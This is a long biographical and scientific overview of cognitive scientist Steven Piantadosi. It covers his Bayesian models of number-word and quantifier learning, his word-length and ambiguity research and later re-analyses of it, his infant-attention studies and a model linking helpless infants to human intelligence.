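# Steven Piantadosi: a professional biography from MIT to UC Berkeley

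## Who is Steven Piantadosi, and what did he work on as a student at MIT?

Steven Piantadosi is an American cognitive scientist who studies how people learn language, concepts and number. He runs the computation and language lab at the University of California, Berkeley. Many people outside his field first heard of him in 2023, when he argued that large language models refute the linguist Noam Chomsky's account of how people come to know a language. He had already argued in his 2011 doctoral thesis that children can work out a good deal of meaning with little innate knowledge specific to language.

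Piantadosi became interested in the study of language in high school through *The Language Instinct*, Steven Pinker's popular book on where language comes from, as he told Guan, Niyogi and colleagues (2022) in *Tackling Language Learning*. The University of North Carolina offered undergraduates little cognitive science, so he studied linguistics and mathematics there. He received his PhD in brain and cognitive sciences from MIT in September 2011, then taught at the University of Rochester until he resigned in 2018. In April 2022, by then a professor at Berkeley, he spoke by video to his old department at MIT on *One model for the learning of language*. That autumn Guan and colleagues described him as an assistant professor of psychology.

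Piantadosi (2011), in *Learning and the language of thought*, the thesis itself, names one supervisor: Edward (Ted) Gibson, a professor of cognitive sciences at MIT. Two other people had a large part in it. In the acknowledgments Piantadosi thanks Gibson and Joshua Tenenbaum together for their guidance, and calls Noah Goodman "a key collaborator on all of these projects". Goodman and Tenenbaum are co-authors of all three main chapters, and their earlier models of concept learning supply much of the machinery. (His MIT work on word length and ambiguity was a separate line of research.)

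The title refers to the language of thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor put forward in 1975. According to the hypothesis, the mind represents concepts as structured expressions built from simpler parts, much as programs are built from basic operations. A primitive is a basic operation that the learner has at the start, without learning it. For number, Piantadosi adds that children need not have the primitives at birth, as long as they have them by the time they start learning number words.

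Fodor's hypothesis is about what thoughts are made of. To explain learning, Piantadosi adds Bayesian inference, which weighs hypotheses by how plausible they were beforehand and how well they predict the data. In this account, children combine primitives into candidate meanings and keep the ones that do best on both counts. He describes the result as empiricist about complex concepts and nativist about the scaffolding. For example, children learn the concept of seven, but not the ability to combine operations.

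### Learning to count

Number words make a good test because children learn them in an odd way. Small children can recite "one, two, three" up to six or beyond without knowing what the words mean. They then become one-knowers, who can hand over one object on request, and later two-knowers, who can hand over one or two but grab a handful when asked for three. Most go on to learn "three" and some "four", and these stages take about a year in all. Then, at around three and a half, they suddenly understand all the number words they can recite. They have grasped the cardinal principle, the rule that the last word reached in a count gives the number of things counted. A learner who only tracked which words go with which sets would learn "five", "six" and "seven" one at a time.

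According to the developmental psychologist Susan Carey, children notice that one more word on the counting list goes with one more thing in the set, and they extend the pattern. Critics found this explanation vague, and some found it circular. Piantadosi, Goodman and Tenenbaum tried to answer both criticisms by building a version of it that runs on a computer.

They gave their learner a short list of primitives:

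- tests for whether a set has exactly one, two or three members;
- operations that combine sets, subtract one from another, or pick out a single member;
- the logical operations "and", "or", "not" and "if";
- operations that step forwards or backwards through the memorised list of number words, or check whether two words match;
- recursion, which lets a program call itself.

A hypothesis is any program made from these that takes a set and returns either a number word or nothing. A two-knower's program returns "one" if the set has exactly one member, "two" if it has exactly two, and nothing otherwise.

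The counting program is hardly longer. If the set has exactly one member, the program returns "one". Otherwise it removes one member, runs itself on the rest, and returns the word that follows that result on the list. Given three ducks, it removes two, one at a time, and gets "one" for the last duck. It then moves one word along the list for each duck removed, to "two" and then "three". The same program works for any set with no more members than the list has words.

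The learner scores each program *L* with Bayes' rule:

P(*L* given the data) ∝ P(*L*) × P(the words heard, given the sets and *L*)

The first factor on the right, the prior, is higher for short programs and programs that re-use the same parts. For any program that uses recursion, it is also multiplied by a small number, γ, on the grounds that a program calling itself has to keep track of where it is. The second factor, the likelihood, measures how well the program predicts the words. Speakers in the model utter the right word for a set with probability α and otherwise pick at random from the *N* words on the list. So each word heard has probability α + (1 − α)/*N* if the program returned that word, (1 − α)/*N* if it returned some other word, and 1/*N* if it returned nothing, which amounts to a blind guess. Returning nothing therefore scores better than returning the wrong word, which is why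 the learner leaves the higher words blank, as children do.

In his main simulation, Piantadosi sets α at 0.75 and the natural logarithm of γ at −25. With ten words on the list, the three probabilities are 0.775, 0.1 and 0.025. Leaving aside the small difference in length between the programs, the penalty on recursion makes the odds about 70 billion to one in favour of the two-knower's program over the counting program. Both programs make the same predictions for sets of one or two, so those sets don't change the odds. But each time the learner hears the right word for a larger set, the odds shift towards counting by a factor of 0.775/0.1, or 7.75. Thirteen such observations outweigh the penalty. A mislabelled set lowers the counting program's odds by a factor of four, so with noise the learner needs about twenty observations.

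A three-knower's program usually replaces the two-knower's before that. A test for "exactly three" adds little complexity and carries no recursion penalty, and "three" is the most common of the words still unexplained. There is no comparably simple test for the next number, because the learner has no primitive for "exactly four". Larger numbers are also rare in speech, so evidence builds up slowly until the counting program becomes more probable than any other and supplies all the remaining words at once. In the model, the change is sudden because there is no gradual route from the three-knower's program to the counting program.

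The simulation used the frequencies of number words in transcripts of English speech around children aged 20 to 40 months. After 200 observations, the simplest counting program was about 60,000 times as probable as a typical three-knower's program. The search had produced about 11,000 programs worth scoring, many of them bizarre, but Piantadosi found that the bizarre ones had almost no probability given the data.

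The modellers put some of this in by hand. The jump comes after "three" partly because the primitives stop at three, and partly because of γ, a free parameter that sets the penalty on recursion. With no extra penalty, the learner starts counting right after "one", and with a much heavier penalty it stays a four-knower for a while. Piantadosi says that the model does not predict when the jump will come. The order of the stages and the suddenness of the change are better evidence for the model, since he found roughly the right pattern across about nineteen orders of magnitude in γ. The model also doesn't explain why real children take so long, because it is an ideal learner model, a statistical model that makes the best use of the data seen so far and serves as a benchmark for human behaviour.

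The model differs from Carey's account in a testable way. In her account, an analogy among the first few number words drives the change, so hearing more about large sets might make no difference. In the model, the only reason to change is that large sets are unexplained, so a child who only ever heard "one", "two" and "three" would never make the change.

### Why don't the numbers wrap round?

The psychologists Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield argued that Carey's theory was circular. The meanings of the first few number words fit ordinary counting, but they fit equally well with a system that starts again after ten, so that "eleven" means one and "twelve" means two. If children who know those first few words never conclude that numbers work this way, the critics argued, they must already have something equivalent to the natural numbers in their heads, and the theory assumes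 what it is meant to explain. The worry has some basis, since one child told an interviewer that numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine" and then start again from zero.

Piantadosi answers that the learner can represent such systems, known as Mod-N systems, but has two reasons to reject them. They predict the wrong words for sets larger than N, and they are longer programs because they need the counting program plus a check for when to start over. When N is huge, the learner can reject them only for their length, because nobody hears enough talk about sets of a million to have evidence against them.

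When he changed the data, the learner could also reach systems other than ordinary counting. When he labelled sets by a system that wraps round at five, it went through the usual early stages and ended up with the wrap-round program, although he had to adjust the search to help it find something so complicated. When the labels distinguished only one from more than one, it quickly learned singular and plural.

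I think this answers the circularity charge as the critics first put it, but the reply depends on wrapping round not being a primitive. Piantadosi concedes that if small children found arithmetic that wraps round easy, the predictions would change substantially. He also leaves one version of the problem open. The model takes the list of number words as given, but a child still has to learn that the list never loops back to "one". He suggests that the same preference for short descriptions would solve this too, but he didn't build that model.

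### Words like "every"

The thesis then covers quantifiers, words such as "every", "most" and "both" that relate one set to another. They pose a well-known puzzle. Whenever "every accordion is heavy" is true, "some accordion is heavy" is also true (given that there are accordions), so a child who thinks "every" means "some" will never hear a true sentence that proves the mistake. Piantadosi's learning model avoids this mistake by also using what speakers could have said but didn't. If "every" meant "some", people would use it in many situations where they say only "some". The model learned eight such words from noisy examples, needing around a hundred for "the" and several hundred for "most". Giving it only the correct meanings to match to words barely helped in most cases, which counts against positing innate restrictions just to make learning possible. The match with children is looser.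 The model made one of their typical mistakes with "every", but only because its primitives included an operation, chosen with children's errors in mind, that expresses the mistake. It also mastered "the" much faster than children, who fail some tests of that word as late as age nine.

### Which primitives do people have?

Both models have the weakness that the modeller chose the primitives. In the last part of the thesis, Piantadosi tries to find them by experiment. This work grew into *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, a 2016 article by Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman. By then Piantadosi was at Rochester.

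The method relies on the fact that a rule's simplicity depends on the language used to express it. "Red or square, but not both" is a long expression if the only connectives are "and", "or" and "not", but it is as short as "red or square" if the language has a primitive meaning "one or the other but not both". If people find the "but not both" rule harder than plain "red or square", they probably lack that primitive. With enough rules, researchers can begin to infer people's primitives from the pattern of difficulty.

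The experimenters recruited 1,596 people online and gave them 108 concepts to learn. Each participant had to work out what "wudsy", a word in an alien language, meant. They saw 25 sets of one to five shapes, varying in colour and size, and judged which shapes in each set were wudsy. After each set they saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen. If they made a mistake, they had to wait five seconds. Some concepts were as simple as "circle". Others, such as "the unique largest", depended on the rest of the set. "Exactly one element is blue" was among the hardest. People were right 78% of the time, compared with 56% for guessing.

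Piantadosi and colleagues then ran a Bayesian learner with each candidate set of primitives, fitted it to people's answers on one sequence of examples per concept, and tested it on another sequence. These are some of the results for concepts that need only logical connectives. Scores closer to zero are better.

| What the learner has | Score on new sequences | Variation in responses explained |
|---|---|---|
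| "and", "or", "not", "implies", "if and only if" | −16,297 | 88% |
| "and", "or", "not", "if and only if" | −16,305 | 88% |
| "and", "or", "not" | −16,427 | 87% |
| "not both" alone | −16,816 | 84% |
| The full set, but no preference for short rules | −19,122 | 77% |
| Similarity to remembered examples, no rules | −23,634 | 55% |

The clearest finding is at the bottom of the table, where a learner that only compares new objects with remembered ones does much worse than any of the rule learners above it. Removing the preference for short rules also makes the fit much worse. The learners at the top are harder to rank. A logician can build every connective out of "not both", and the data count against people thinking that way, but even that learner explains 84% of the variation. The full set of connectives came first, but a statistical test could not distinguish it from plain "and", "or" and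 "not". The ranking also depends on the measure, since the plain set better predicted which concepts people would find hard on average.

For the richer concepts, the best fit included first-order quantification (statements about all or some objects) but not second-order quantification (statements about all or some properties or sets). These findings concern what comes naturally to adults in one kind of task. The authors point out that people can understand "not both" when they need to, and that an adult's primitives may include things learned in childhood.

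### Is any of this learning?

Fodor, who proposed the language of thought hypothesis, would have said that none of these models learns a concept. He defended a radical form of concept nativism, which holds that nearly every concept a single word can express is innate rather than learned, including, in his famous example, CARBURETOR.

Fodor's argument is harder to dismiss than his conclusion. He says that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis and testing it. To test whether "wudsy" means *green or triangular*, you have to be able to think *green or triangular*. So you already have the concept, and evidence can only make you more confident that the word expresses it. This describes Piantadosi's models rather well. The counting program is among the learner's possible hypotheses from the start, and the data only make it more probable.

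Piantadosi's first answer, in his thesis, was that new concepts come from new combinations. In a powerful enough language, even a concept with no obvious definition, such as BUREAUCRAT, could be a program built from simple parts. This addresses Fodor's claim that most everyday concepts have no parts, but it leaves the argument about hypotheses largely unanswered.

He returned to the question fourteen years later with Joshua Rule, a colleague at Berkeley. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) start by conceding Fodor's claim that learning cannot increase what a mind can express in principle, just as no program written in Python lets Python express something it couldn't before. They argue that human minds probably have no such power left to gain, because nothing can express more than a system that can in principle carry out any computation. But people have limited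 time and memory, so building and keeping a new combination changes what they can actually think, even if an unlimited mind could have reached the same thought.

They also argue that concepts very likely have internal computational structure, perhaps made of parts that are not themselves concepts, so a person can assemble a concept without already having it. They add that having a concept is a matter of degree, which they propose to measure with tools from information theory, whereas Fodor's argument requires that a person either has a concept or doesn't.

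If Rule and Piantadosi are right, Fodor cannot infer that nobody learns CARBURETOR from the claim that learning adds no expressive power in principle, and that inference is what made his view radical. The weakest part of their argument is probably the claim about internal structure, which they find very likely but do not support with a worked-out analysis of everyday concepts. A defender of Fodor could also use a distinction that the philosopher Georges Rey had already drawn in his reply to Carey's account of number. Rey separated the expressive power a mind has in practice from the power it has in principle, and argued that learning increases only the first. Rule and Piantadosi can accept that and still say that a three-year-old who has just worked out how to count has learned something new.

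## Are words shaped for efficient communication?

While working on his thesis, Piantadosi also studied what determines word length with Gibson and Harry Tily, who became a postdoctoral researcher at MIT. In their 2009 conference paper, *The Communicative Lexicon Hypothesis*, they asked whether efficient communication also explains properties of the vocabulary. Their 2011 paper on word length, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, brought Piantadosi his first wide notice.

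It revised a theory from the 1930s by George Zipf, a Harvard scholar. Zipf observed that frequent words tend to be short, and explained this by least effort, since people save the most work by shortening the words they use most. The pattern is well supported. Levshina (2022), in *Frequency, Informativity and Word Length*, cites a survey that found it in all 986 languages examined, from 80 families. But frequency leaves much of the variation in word length unexplained. "Mind" and "organization" are about equally common in English, but "organization" is three times as long. Piantadosi thought Zipf had left out how words depend on their neighbours.

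### Measuring how predictable a word is

The surprisal of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability. In base 2 it is measured in bits, so an event with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits. Piantadosi gave the US National Science Foundation (NSF) the example of "football", which has low surprisal after "Monday night" because it is easy to guess. By contrast, almost any word is hard to guess after "I ate".

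The 2011 measure averages a word's surprisal over all the places where it occurs:

I(*w*) = −Σ P(*c* given *w*) × log₂ P(*w* given *c*)

Here *w* is the word, *c* is the sequence of words just before it, and the sum runs over all such sequences. In practice, the researchers calculate the word's surprisal at each occurrence and take the mean.

Suppose two words each account for one in every 1,024 words of a language. The first appears mostly in set phrases. The preceding words give it a probability of 1/2 in half of its occurrences, 1/4 in a quarter, and 1/64 in the remaining quarter. Its average surprisal is (0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 2) + (0.25 × 6), or 2.5 bits. The second word always has a probability of 1/256, so its average is 8 bits. Zipf's theory predicts that the two words will be about the same length, whereas Piantadosi's predicts that the first will be shorter.

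The reasoning is that listeners can take in only so much information per second. An efficient speaker would stay just under that limit the whole time, so a word that carries more information should take longer to say.

In *Reply to Reilly and Kean* (2011), Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson agreed with their two critics that the measure of information ignores what a word refers to and what it connotes. It gives only the number of bits that the best possible code would need to convey that the word had occurred. The critics had wondered whether verbs and abstract nouns carry more information than concrete nouns. Piantadosi and his colleagues found that they do. Verbs and abstract nouns averaged 8.23 on the measure and 7.24 letters in length, compared with 7.52 and 5.99 for concrete nouns.

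### The 2011 result

In *Word lengths are optimized for efficient communication*, the three compared the two theories in 11 European languages. They took their counts from a huge collection of web pages that Google had released. Web text is full of strings such as "www", so they kept only words that also occur in film subtitles and analysed the 25,000 most frequent in each language.

Average surprisal given the two preceding words predicted word length better than frequency did in 10 of the 11 languages, all except Polish. It was the better predictor in all 11 when calculated from one preceding word, but in only seven when calculated from three, perhaps because long sequences are too rare to count reliably.

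According to MIT News, information content explained about 10% of the variation in word length, roughly three times as much as frequency did. In English, information content explained 9% and frequency 1%. Gibson acknowledged that the data were noisy and had counterexamples, such as "menu" and "selection", which carry about the same amount of information despite their different lengths. Information content left about nine-tenths of the variation unexplained, so "optimized" was a strong word to use in the title.

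### Could a monkey do it?

In the 1950s, the psychologist George Miller objected to Zipf's theory, pointing out that a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random, including the space bar, would also produce short words more often than long ones. Roger Levy, a linguist then at the University of California, San Diego, told MIT News that random typing could not explain the new findings.

Before the end of the year, Ramon Ferrer-i-Cancho and Fermín Moscoso del Prado Martín argued in *Information content versus word length in random typing* that random typing could explain at least part of the findings. If a monkey types on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar, and is equally likely to hit any key, every extra letter makes a particular word 27 times less probable. This adds log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, to the word's surprisal. Counting the space that ends it, a particular three-letter word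 has a surprisal of about 19 bits, and a four-letter word about 23.8. Surprisal therefore rises in a straight line with length, even though the monkey isn't communicating anything. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Moscoso del Prado Martín proved that the same holds on average when some letters are more likely than others. They concluded that a straight-line relation is no evidence that speakers optimise anything.

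Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson replied in 2013 in *Information content versus word length in natural language*. They said their main finding had always been that average surprisal predicts word length better than frequency does, and that the straight line was secondary. A typing monkey ignores the words it has already typed, so the two measures are identical in its output and neither can predict length better than the other. They added that the monkey's straight line depends on it making up each word letter by letter, whereas people know whole words and choose them for their meaning.

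They also cited an experiment that Piantadosi and Gibson had run with Kyle Mahowald and Evelina Fedorenko. People chose between pairs such as "chimp" and "chimpanzee" to complete a sentence, and preferred the short form when the context made the word predictable. Over generations, such choices could shorten words that are usually predictable.

The reply's first point is decisive against the random-typing argument, and Ferrer-i-Cancho has since stopped using random typing as a baseline. *The optimality of word lengths* (Petrini, Casas-i-Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, rejects that baseline partly because of a later proof that random typing is itself an optimal way of coding. But the reply works only if surprisal predicts word length better than frequency does.

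### What happened with cleaner data

Stephan Meylan and Thomas Griffiths examined the strings that the 2011 study had counted as words. The Polish list included "taaaak" and "danke", and the Spanish list included "although" and "however". In five of the ten languages other than English, more than a tenth of the "words" were in an English dictionary but not in that language's own dictionary. The 2011 study had also stripped accents, which merged pairs such as the Spanish *si* ("if") and *sí* ("yes").

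In *The Challenges of Large-Scale, Web-Based Language Datasets*, Meylan and Griffiths (2021) restored the accents and kept only dictionary words. Surprisal still predicted word length better than frequency did in English and French, but frequency was the better predictor in Czech, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Swedish. There was no significant difference in German, Italian or Portuguese. They attribute the change to the stray strings, which tend to be short and rare but highly predictable where they occur. Including them strengthens the link between length and surprisal and weakens the link with frequency.

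Koplenig, Kupietz and Wolfer (2022), in *Testing the Relationship between Word Length, Frequency, and Predictability*, then used a much cleaner source, 43 billion words of German collected for linguistic research. For the 25,000 most frequent words, frequency predicted word length better than surprisal did in every version of the analysis. Surprisal was the better predictor when they included the 100,000 or 200,000 most frequent words, so the result depends partly on how many rare words a researcher includes. They also had recordings that showed how long people take to say each word, which is closer to what the theory is about. Once they controlled for frequency, surprisal had almost no relation to speaking time.

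All of these languages are European. Natalia Levshina analysed Arabic, Finnish, Hungarian, Indonesian, Russian, Spanish and Turkish, using one preceding word as context, the setting that had suited the 2011 theory best. Surprisal predicted word length consistently better than frequency only in Indonesian. In Arabic the relation was reversed, with more predictable words tending to be longer, which Levshina attributes to grammar. In the Arabic for "the European Union", the adjective comes after the noun and is easy to guess from it, but it is long because it carries its own definite article. In Arabic, Spanish and Turkish, a word's length was more closely related to how predictable it was from the *next* word than to its frequency.

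The most damaging re-analysis, *Revisiting the Optimality of Word Lengths* (Pimentel, Meister and colleagues, 2023), re-examined the theory as well as the data. It showed that making length proportional to average surprisal does not keep the flow of information as even as possible. Suppose listeners can handle two bits per letter, and a word appears in eleven equally likely contexts, with a surprisal of 2 bits in ten of them and 24 bits in the eleventh. Its average surprisal is 4 bits, so the 2011 rule gives it two letters. In the eleventh context it then delivers 12 bits per letter, six times the limit. If the penalty for a mismatch is the square of the gap between the actual rate and two bits per letter, the best length is seven letters, which cuts the average penalty from 10 to about 2.9. The corrected rule adds the variance divided by the average to the average surprisal, then divides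 the total by the listener's capacity.

On Wikipedia text in 13 languages, frequency predicted word length with less error than either the original or the corrected surprisal rule. Surprisal had the stronger correlation with length only in English. Pimentel and colleagues estimated surprisal with transformers, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, whereas the 2011 study counted short sequences of words. The better their model predicted text, the worse its surprisal estimates predicted word length. Weaker models gave estimates closer to plain frequency, so the 2011 measure may have done well partly because it was crude. However, the derivation of the frequency rule accounts for some constraints on real words, such as the need to keep different words distinct, that the derivation of the surprisal rules ignores.

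The 2011 finding therefore does not hold as a general law. Drawing on the 2021 and 2022 studies rather than a new test of their own, Petrini and colleagues call the effect weaker than Zipf's and unsupported in some of the languages tested. It has held up best in English, and even there it depends on the measure. Zipf's older pattern is stronger. Petrini and colleagues scored languages on a scale where 0% means that words and lengths are paired at random and 100% means that ranking words from most to least frequent also ranks them from shortest to longest. The average was 62% or 67% for written length, depending on the source, and 65% for spoken length. These results do not undermine the "chimp" experiment's finding that people prefer short forms for predictable words, but that preference has affected vocabularies much less than the 2011 paper reported.

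### Why ambiguity may be useful

In the same period, the three responded to a more direct challenge to the idea that language is built for communication. Noam Chomsky had suggested in 2002 that its use for communication might be "a kind of epiphenomenon", or by-product. He argued that language would be badly designed if the aim were never to misunderstand each other, because it is ambiguous. *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, published in *Cognition* in 2012, gives two arguments that ambiguity instead makes language better suited to communication.

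The first uses entropy, which is average surprisal applied to meanings:

H(*M*) = −Σ P(*m*) × log₂ P(*m*)

If "run" had four equally likely meanings, a listener with no context would need 2 bits of information to identify the intended one. If the conversation had already ruled out two of them, 1 bit would be enough. Whenever context is informative about meaning, it reduces the listener's uncertainty. An efficient code supplies only the information that is still missing, so its words are ambiguous in isolation. The argument assumes that speaker and listener can use the context in much the same way.

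The first argument shows why ambiguity should exist, and the second shows where to look for it. Some meanings rarely come up in the same situation, such as a run in a stocking and a run in baseball. A language could give each its own word, one easy to say and one harder, but if it uses the easy word for both, speakers save effort and listeners rarely get confused. Short, frequent and easily pronounced forms should therefore have more meanings than others. This saves effort overall only if listeners can easily work out the intended meaning, and Piantadosi and colleagues cite evidence that they usually can. In one experiment, speakers said "small bat" when a large bat was also in view, but made much less effort to distinguish a baseball bat from the animal.

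They tested the prediction in three ways:

- In English, German and Dutch dictionaries, they counted how many words share each spoken form, as "we" and "wee" do.
- For English nouns, verbs and adjectives, they counted the related senses of each word.
- In all three languages, they counted how many words each syllable appears in.

Shorter and more frequent forms had more meanings in both word-level tests, with the other factors controlled for. The third factor, how typical a word's sequence of sounds is of its language, had the predicted effect in most analyses, but not for English homophones. Contrary to the prediction, longer German syllables appeared in more words.

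Piantadosi and colleagues thought these results were hard to explain without a pressure for efficiency. But chance is a serious alternative explanation, because there are far fewer possible short words than long ones, so short words will sound alike more often even if nothing favours re-using them. Sean Trott and Benjamin Bergen tested this in 2020 by generating artificial vocabularies with the same word lengths and sound patterns as real ones. The artificial vocabularies had more words that sound alike than the real languages did, and those words clustered even more heavily among short forms. Real languages may therefore be under some pressure against this kind of ambiguity. This weakens the evidence from words that sound alike, but it doesn't affect the mathematical argument, which doesn't predict how much ambiguity any particular language should have.

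The linguist Peter Svenonius objected that the paper misses Chomsky's point. In the passage it quotes, Chomsky says that whether language is well designed for use is the wrong question. A linguist can accept that ambiguity is useful and still believe that grammar arose for another reason, such as organising thought. Counting the meanings of words and syllables cannot settle why grammar arose. But if the paper's first argument is right, it removes one of Chomsky's reasons for thinking that language is poorly suited to communication.

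### Do people need language to think?

Piantadosi returned to the larger dispute in 2024 with Gibson and Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT. Their article in *Nature*, *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, relies mainly on evidence from the brain. Certain areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, respond strongly when people understand or produce sentences. The same areas respond little or not at all when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or work out what someone else believes. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after brain damage can still do these things. Other people have fairly good language but serious difficulties with reasoning. The article also makes the argument from efficiency, that languages have many features that make them easy to produce and understand.

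The brain evidence is stronger than the word counts because it directly tests whether people can still think after losing language. It is evidence against the view that adults need language to reason. It is less informative about whether language helps children develop ways of thinking, or about what language was for when it first evolved. The philosopher Guy Dove told the *New York Times* that the authors go too far in separating language from thought, especially complex thought. Dove agreed that people can think without language, but said that language can improve their thinking, as when someone considers democracy by rehearsing conversations about it.

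## What did he do at Rochester, and why did he leave?

Piantadosi moved to the University of Rochester, in New York State, while the argument over word length was going on. He was in its department of brain and cognitive sciences by May 2012, eight months after his PhD, and was an assistant professor by May 2016, according to the university's *Did human-like intelligence evolve to care for helpless babies?* (2016). In March 2017, the university reported in *Piantadosi named ‘rising star’ by Association for Psychological Science* that the association had given him its Rising Star award, which is for researchers in the early years after their PhD.

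He published *The Logical Primitives of Thought* in these years, but much of his new work was about infants. He worked mainly with Celeste Kidd and Richard Aslin, two developmental psychologists in the department. In the word-length research, Piantadosi had argued that speakers keep the flow of information to listeners fairly even. With Kidd and Aslin, he asked whether babies also regulate how much information they take in.

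### When do babies look away?

Psychologists had long suspected that infants prefer things that are neither too simple nor too complex. But they usually judged complexity by intuition, or worked it out afterwards from the same looking times they were trying to explain. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, used an ideal learner model to calculate the surprisal of each event in advance. (The name comes from the fairy-tale girl who wants her porridge neither too hot nor too cold.)

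In the first experiment, 42 infants aged seven or eight months each saw 42 animated displays. In each one, a patterned screen rose and fell repeatedly in front of a toy or other familiar object. The object was always there the first time. After that it appeared with a probability that was fixed within each display but ranged from zero to one across displays. Each display ran until the infant looked away for a full second. The babies sat on their parents' laps, and the parents wore visors and listened to music so that they couldn't influence the babies.

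The model predicts each event from a running count of what has happened so far. It starts with an imaginary count of one for every possible outcome, so that it never treats anything as impossible:

P(next event is *k*) = (times *k* has occurred + 1) / (events so far + number of possible outcomes)

A means the object is there, and B means it is missing. After four A's, another A has a probability of 5/6 and a surprisal of 0.26 bits, while a B has a probability of 1/6 and a surprisal of 2.58 bits. Kidd and colleagues predicted that babies would tend to look away at either one, because they can learn almost nothing from the A, and the B suggests the sequence may be too hard to predict. After three A's and two B's, another B has a probability of 3/7 and a surprisal of 1.22 bits, which should hold a baby's attention.

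The infants behaved roughly as predicted. Their chance of looking away followed a U-shaped curve as surprisal increased, with its lowest point near 1.25 bits. But the effect was small. After the researchers allowed for how long babies tend to watch any display, an event one standard deviation from the average surprisal raised the chance of looking away by about 5%. The p-value was 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

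The second experiment gave stronger results. Thirty infants saw 32 displays, each with three boxes, and a different object popped out of each box. The corresponding increase was 31% with the same model and 43% (p ≈ 0.00002) with a version that also learned which object tended to follow which.

Both analyses pooled all the babies, so the average could be U-shaped even if no individual baby preferred the middle. This could happen if some infants looked away only from predictable events and others only from surprising ones. In *Rich analysis and rational models*, Piantadosi, Kidd and Aslin tested this by estimating a separate curve for each infant. Most of the curves were U-shaped, although each was very uncertain on its own.

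They also added forgetting to the model, and the best fit had the infants forgetting quickly. Suppose an infant has seen object A and then object B, while a third, C, is still hidden. The 2012 model gives A and B a 40% chance each of appearing next, and C 20%. With the typical values estimated for the infants, the chances are 30% for A, 43% for B and 27% for C, so A is almost forgotten after one more event. The 2012 model therefore assumes a much better memory than the infants seem to have, and its figure of 1.25 bits is better read as a rough guide than as a measurement of what infants prefer.

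Later tests have mostly found the U-shape again, but not always with the same version of the model. In *The Goldilocks Effect in Infant Auditory Attention*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin played 34 infants sequences of sounds such as a door closing or a train whistle. The U-shape was significant when the model tracked which sound followed which, but not when it only counted sounds. The researchers excluded 41% of the trials because the infants attended to fewer than four sounds. In *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022) found the reverse in five monkeys: the U-shape remained after statistical controls with the counting model, but not with the order-tracking model. They suggest that the monkeys' earlier training had made simple counts more useful to them. That may be right, but having two versions of the model gives researchers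 two chances of finding a U-shape. Wu and colleagues also cite a study that found the pattern in young children. Kidd was an author of all these studies, so the effect still needs more testing by independent groups.

Experiments of a different kind have not found the U-shape. When 103 infants aged seven to ten months saw the same animated animal up to nine times, their interest simply declined. The original result also has a rival explanation. Poli, Serino and colleagues, in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, found that infants' looking depended on how surprising each event was, how predictable the whole sequence was, and how much progress they were making in learning it. Babies can often learn most from moderately surprising events, so seeking out learning could produce a U-shape even if infants don't prefer a particular level of surprisal.

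### Did helpless babies make humans intelligent?

Piantadosi and Kidd's next joint project was more speculative. Piantadosi recalled in Scientific American's *Does a Newborn's Helplessness Hold the Key to Human Smarts?* that they were playing with his niece when it struck them that "it takes a lot of human abilities to take care of this kid".

In *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants* (2016), Piantadosi and Kidd proposed that human intelligence grew through a feedback loop. Babies with large heads must be born early, or they may not survive birth. Babies born early are helpless, so they need intelligent parents. Intelligent parents need large brains, and they pass those on to their children, who must then be born earlier still.

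They built a model to check that such a loop could work. In the model, an individual has an adult head radius *R*, an age at birth *T* (in months from conception) and a level of intelligence. A standard growth curve gives the size of the head at birth. The chance of surviving birth drops once that size passes 5.48 cm, a typical radius for a human newborn. The chance of then surviving childhood is

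P(survive childhood) = e^(−0.4 *M* / *I*)

where *I* is the parent's intelligence and *M* is the number of months from birth until the head has almost reached its adult size. Doubling the parent's intelligence therefore halves the rate at which children die.

Multiplying the two chances shows how the loop works. The table gives the resulting chance of surviving to adulthood for a typical human head and for a head half as big. It sets the parent's intelligence equal to the adult head radius, as Piantadosi and Kidd do when they map the outcomes.

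| Adult head radius | Born at 9 months | Born at 12 months | Born at 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 cm | 36% | 44% | 54% |
| 8.4 cm | 52% | 17% | 7% |

The larger head is an advantage if birth comes at 9 months, because the parents are more intelligent, but it is usually fatal if birth comes at 15 months. A large-headed species therefore does better with earlier births, and an early-born species does better with larger heads, so each change favours the other. A small-headed species does better with later births, so this feedback never starts.

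Piantadosi and Kidd then simulated populations of 1,000 individuals over 100 generations, with random mutations. Only populations that started with early enough births and large enough brains evolved towards very high intelligence. The rest drifted towards smaller brains and later births. The simulation shows the loop is possible, but something else must have brought human ancestors to the starting point. Piantadosi and Kidd suggest it may have been one of the environmental pressures already proposed in other theories. They also say that the results are sensitive to the model's settings and that readers should treat the theory as tentative.

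If the theory is right, primates with more helpless young should be more intelligent. To test this, Piantadosi and Kidd used age at weaning as a measure of helplessness and compared it with scores from an earlier analysis of many experiments on primate cognition. Across 23 groups of closely related species, not including humans, the rank correlation was 0.62. This means that if you pick two of the groups at random, the one that weans later is the more intelligent about 81% of the time. The relationship persisted when they allowed for shared ancestry, and it remained significant, or nearly so, when they controlled for brain size, body size and similar measures one at a time.

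This is good evidence that weaning age and intelligence go together in primates, but it doesn't show which causes which. The evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar told Scientific American that the two had found "the consequence of evolution, not the cause". He thinks animals become intelligent to cope with upheavals in their environment, and that this then changes how they raise their young.

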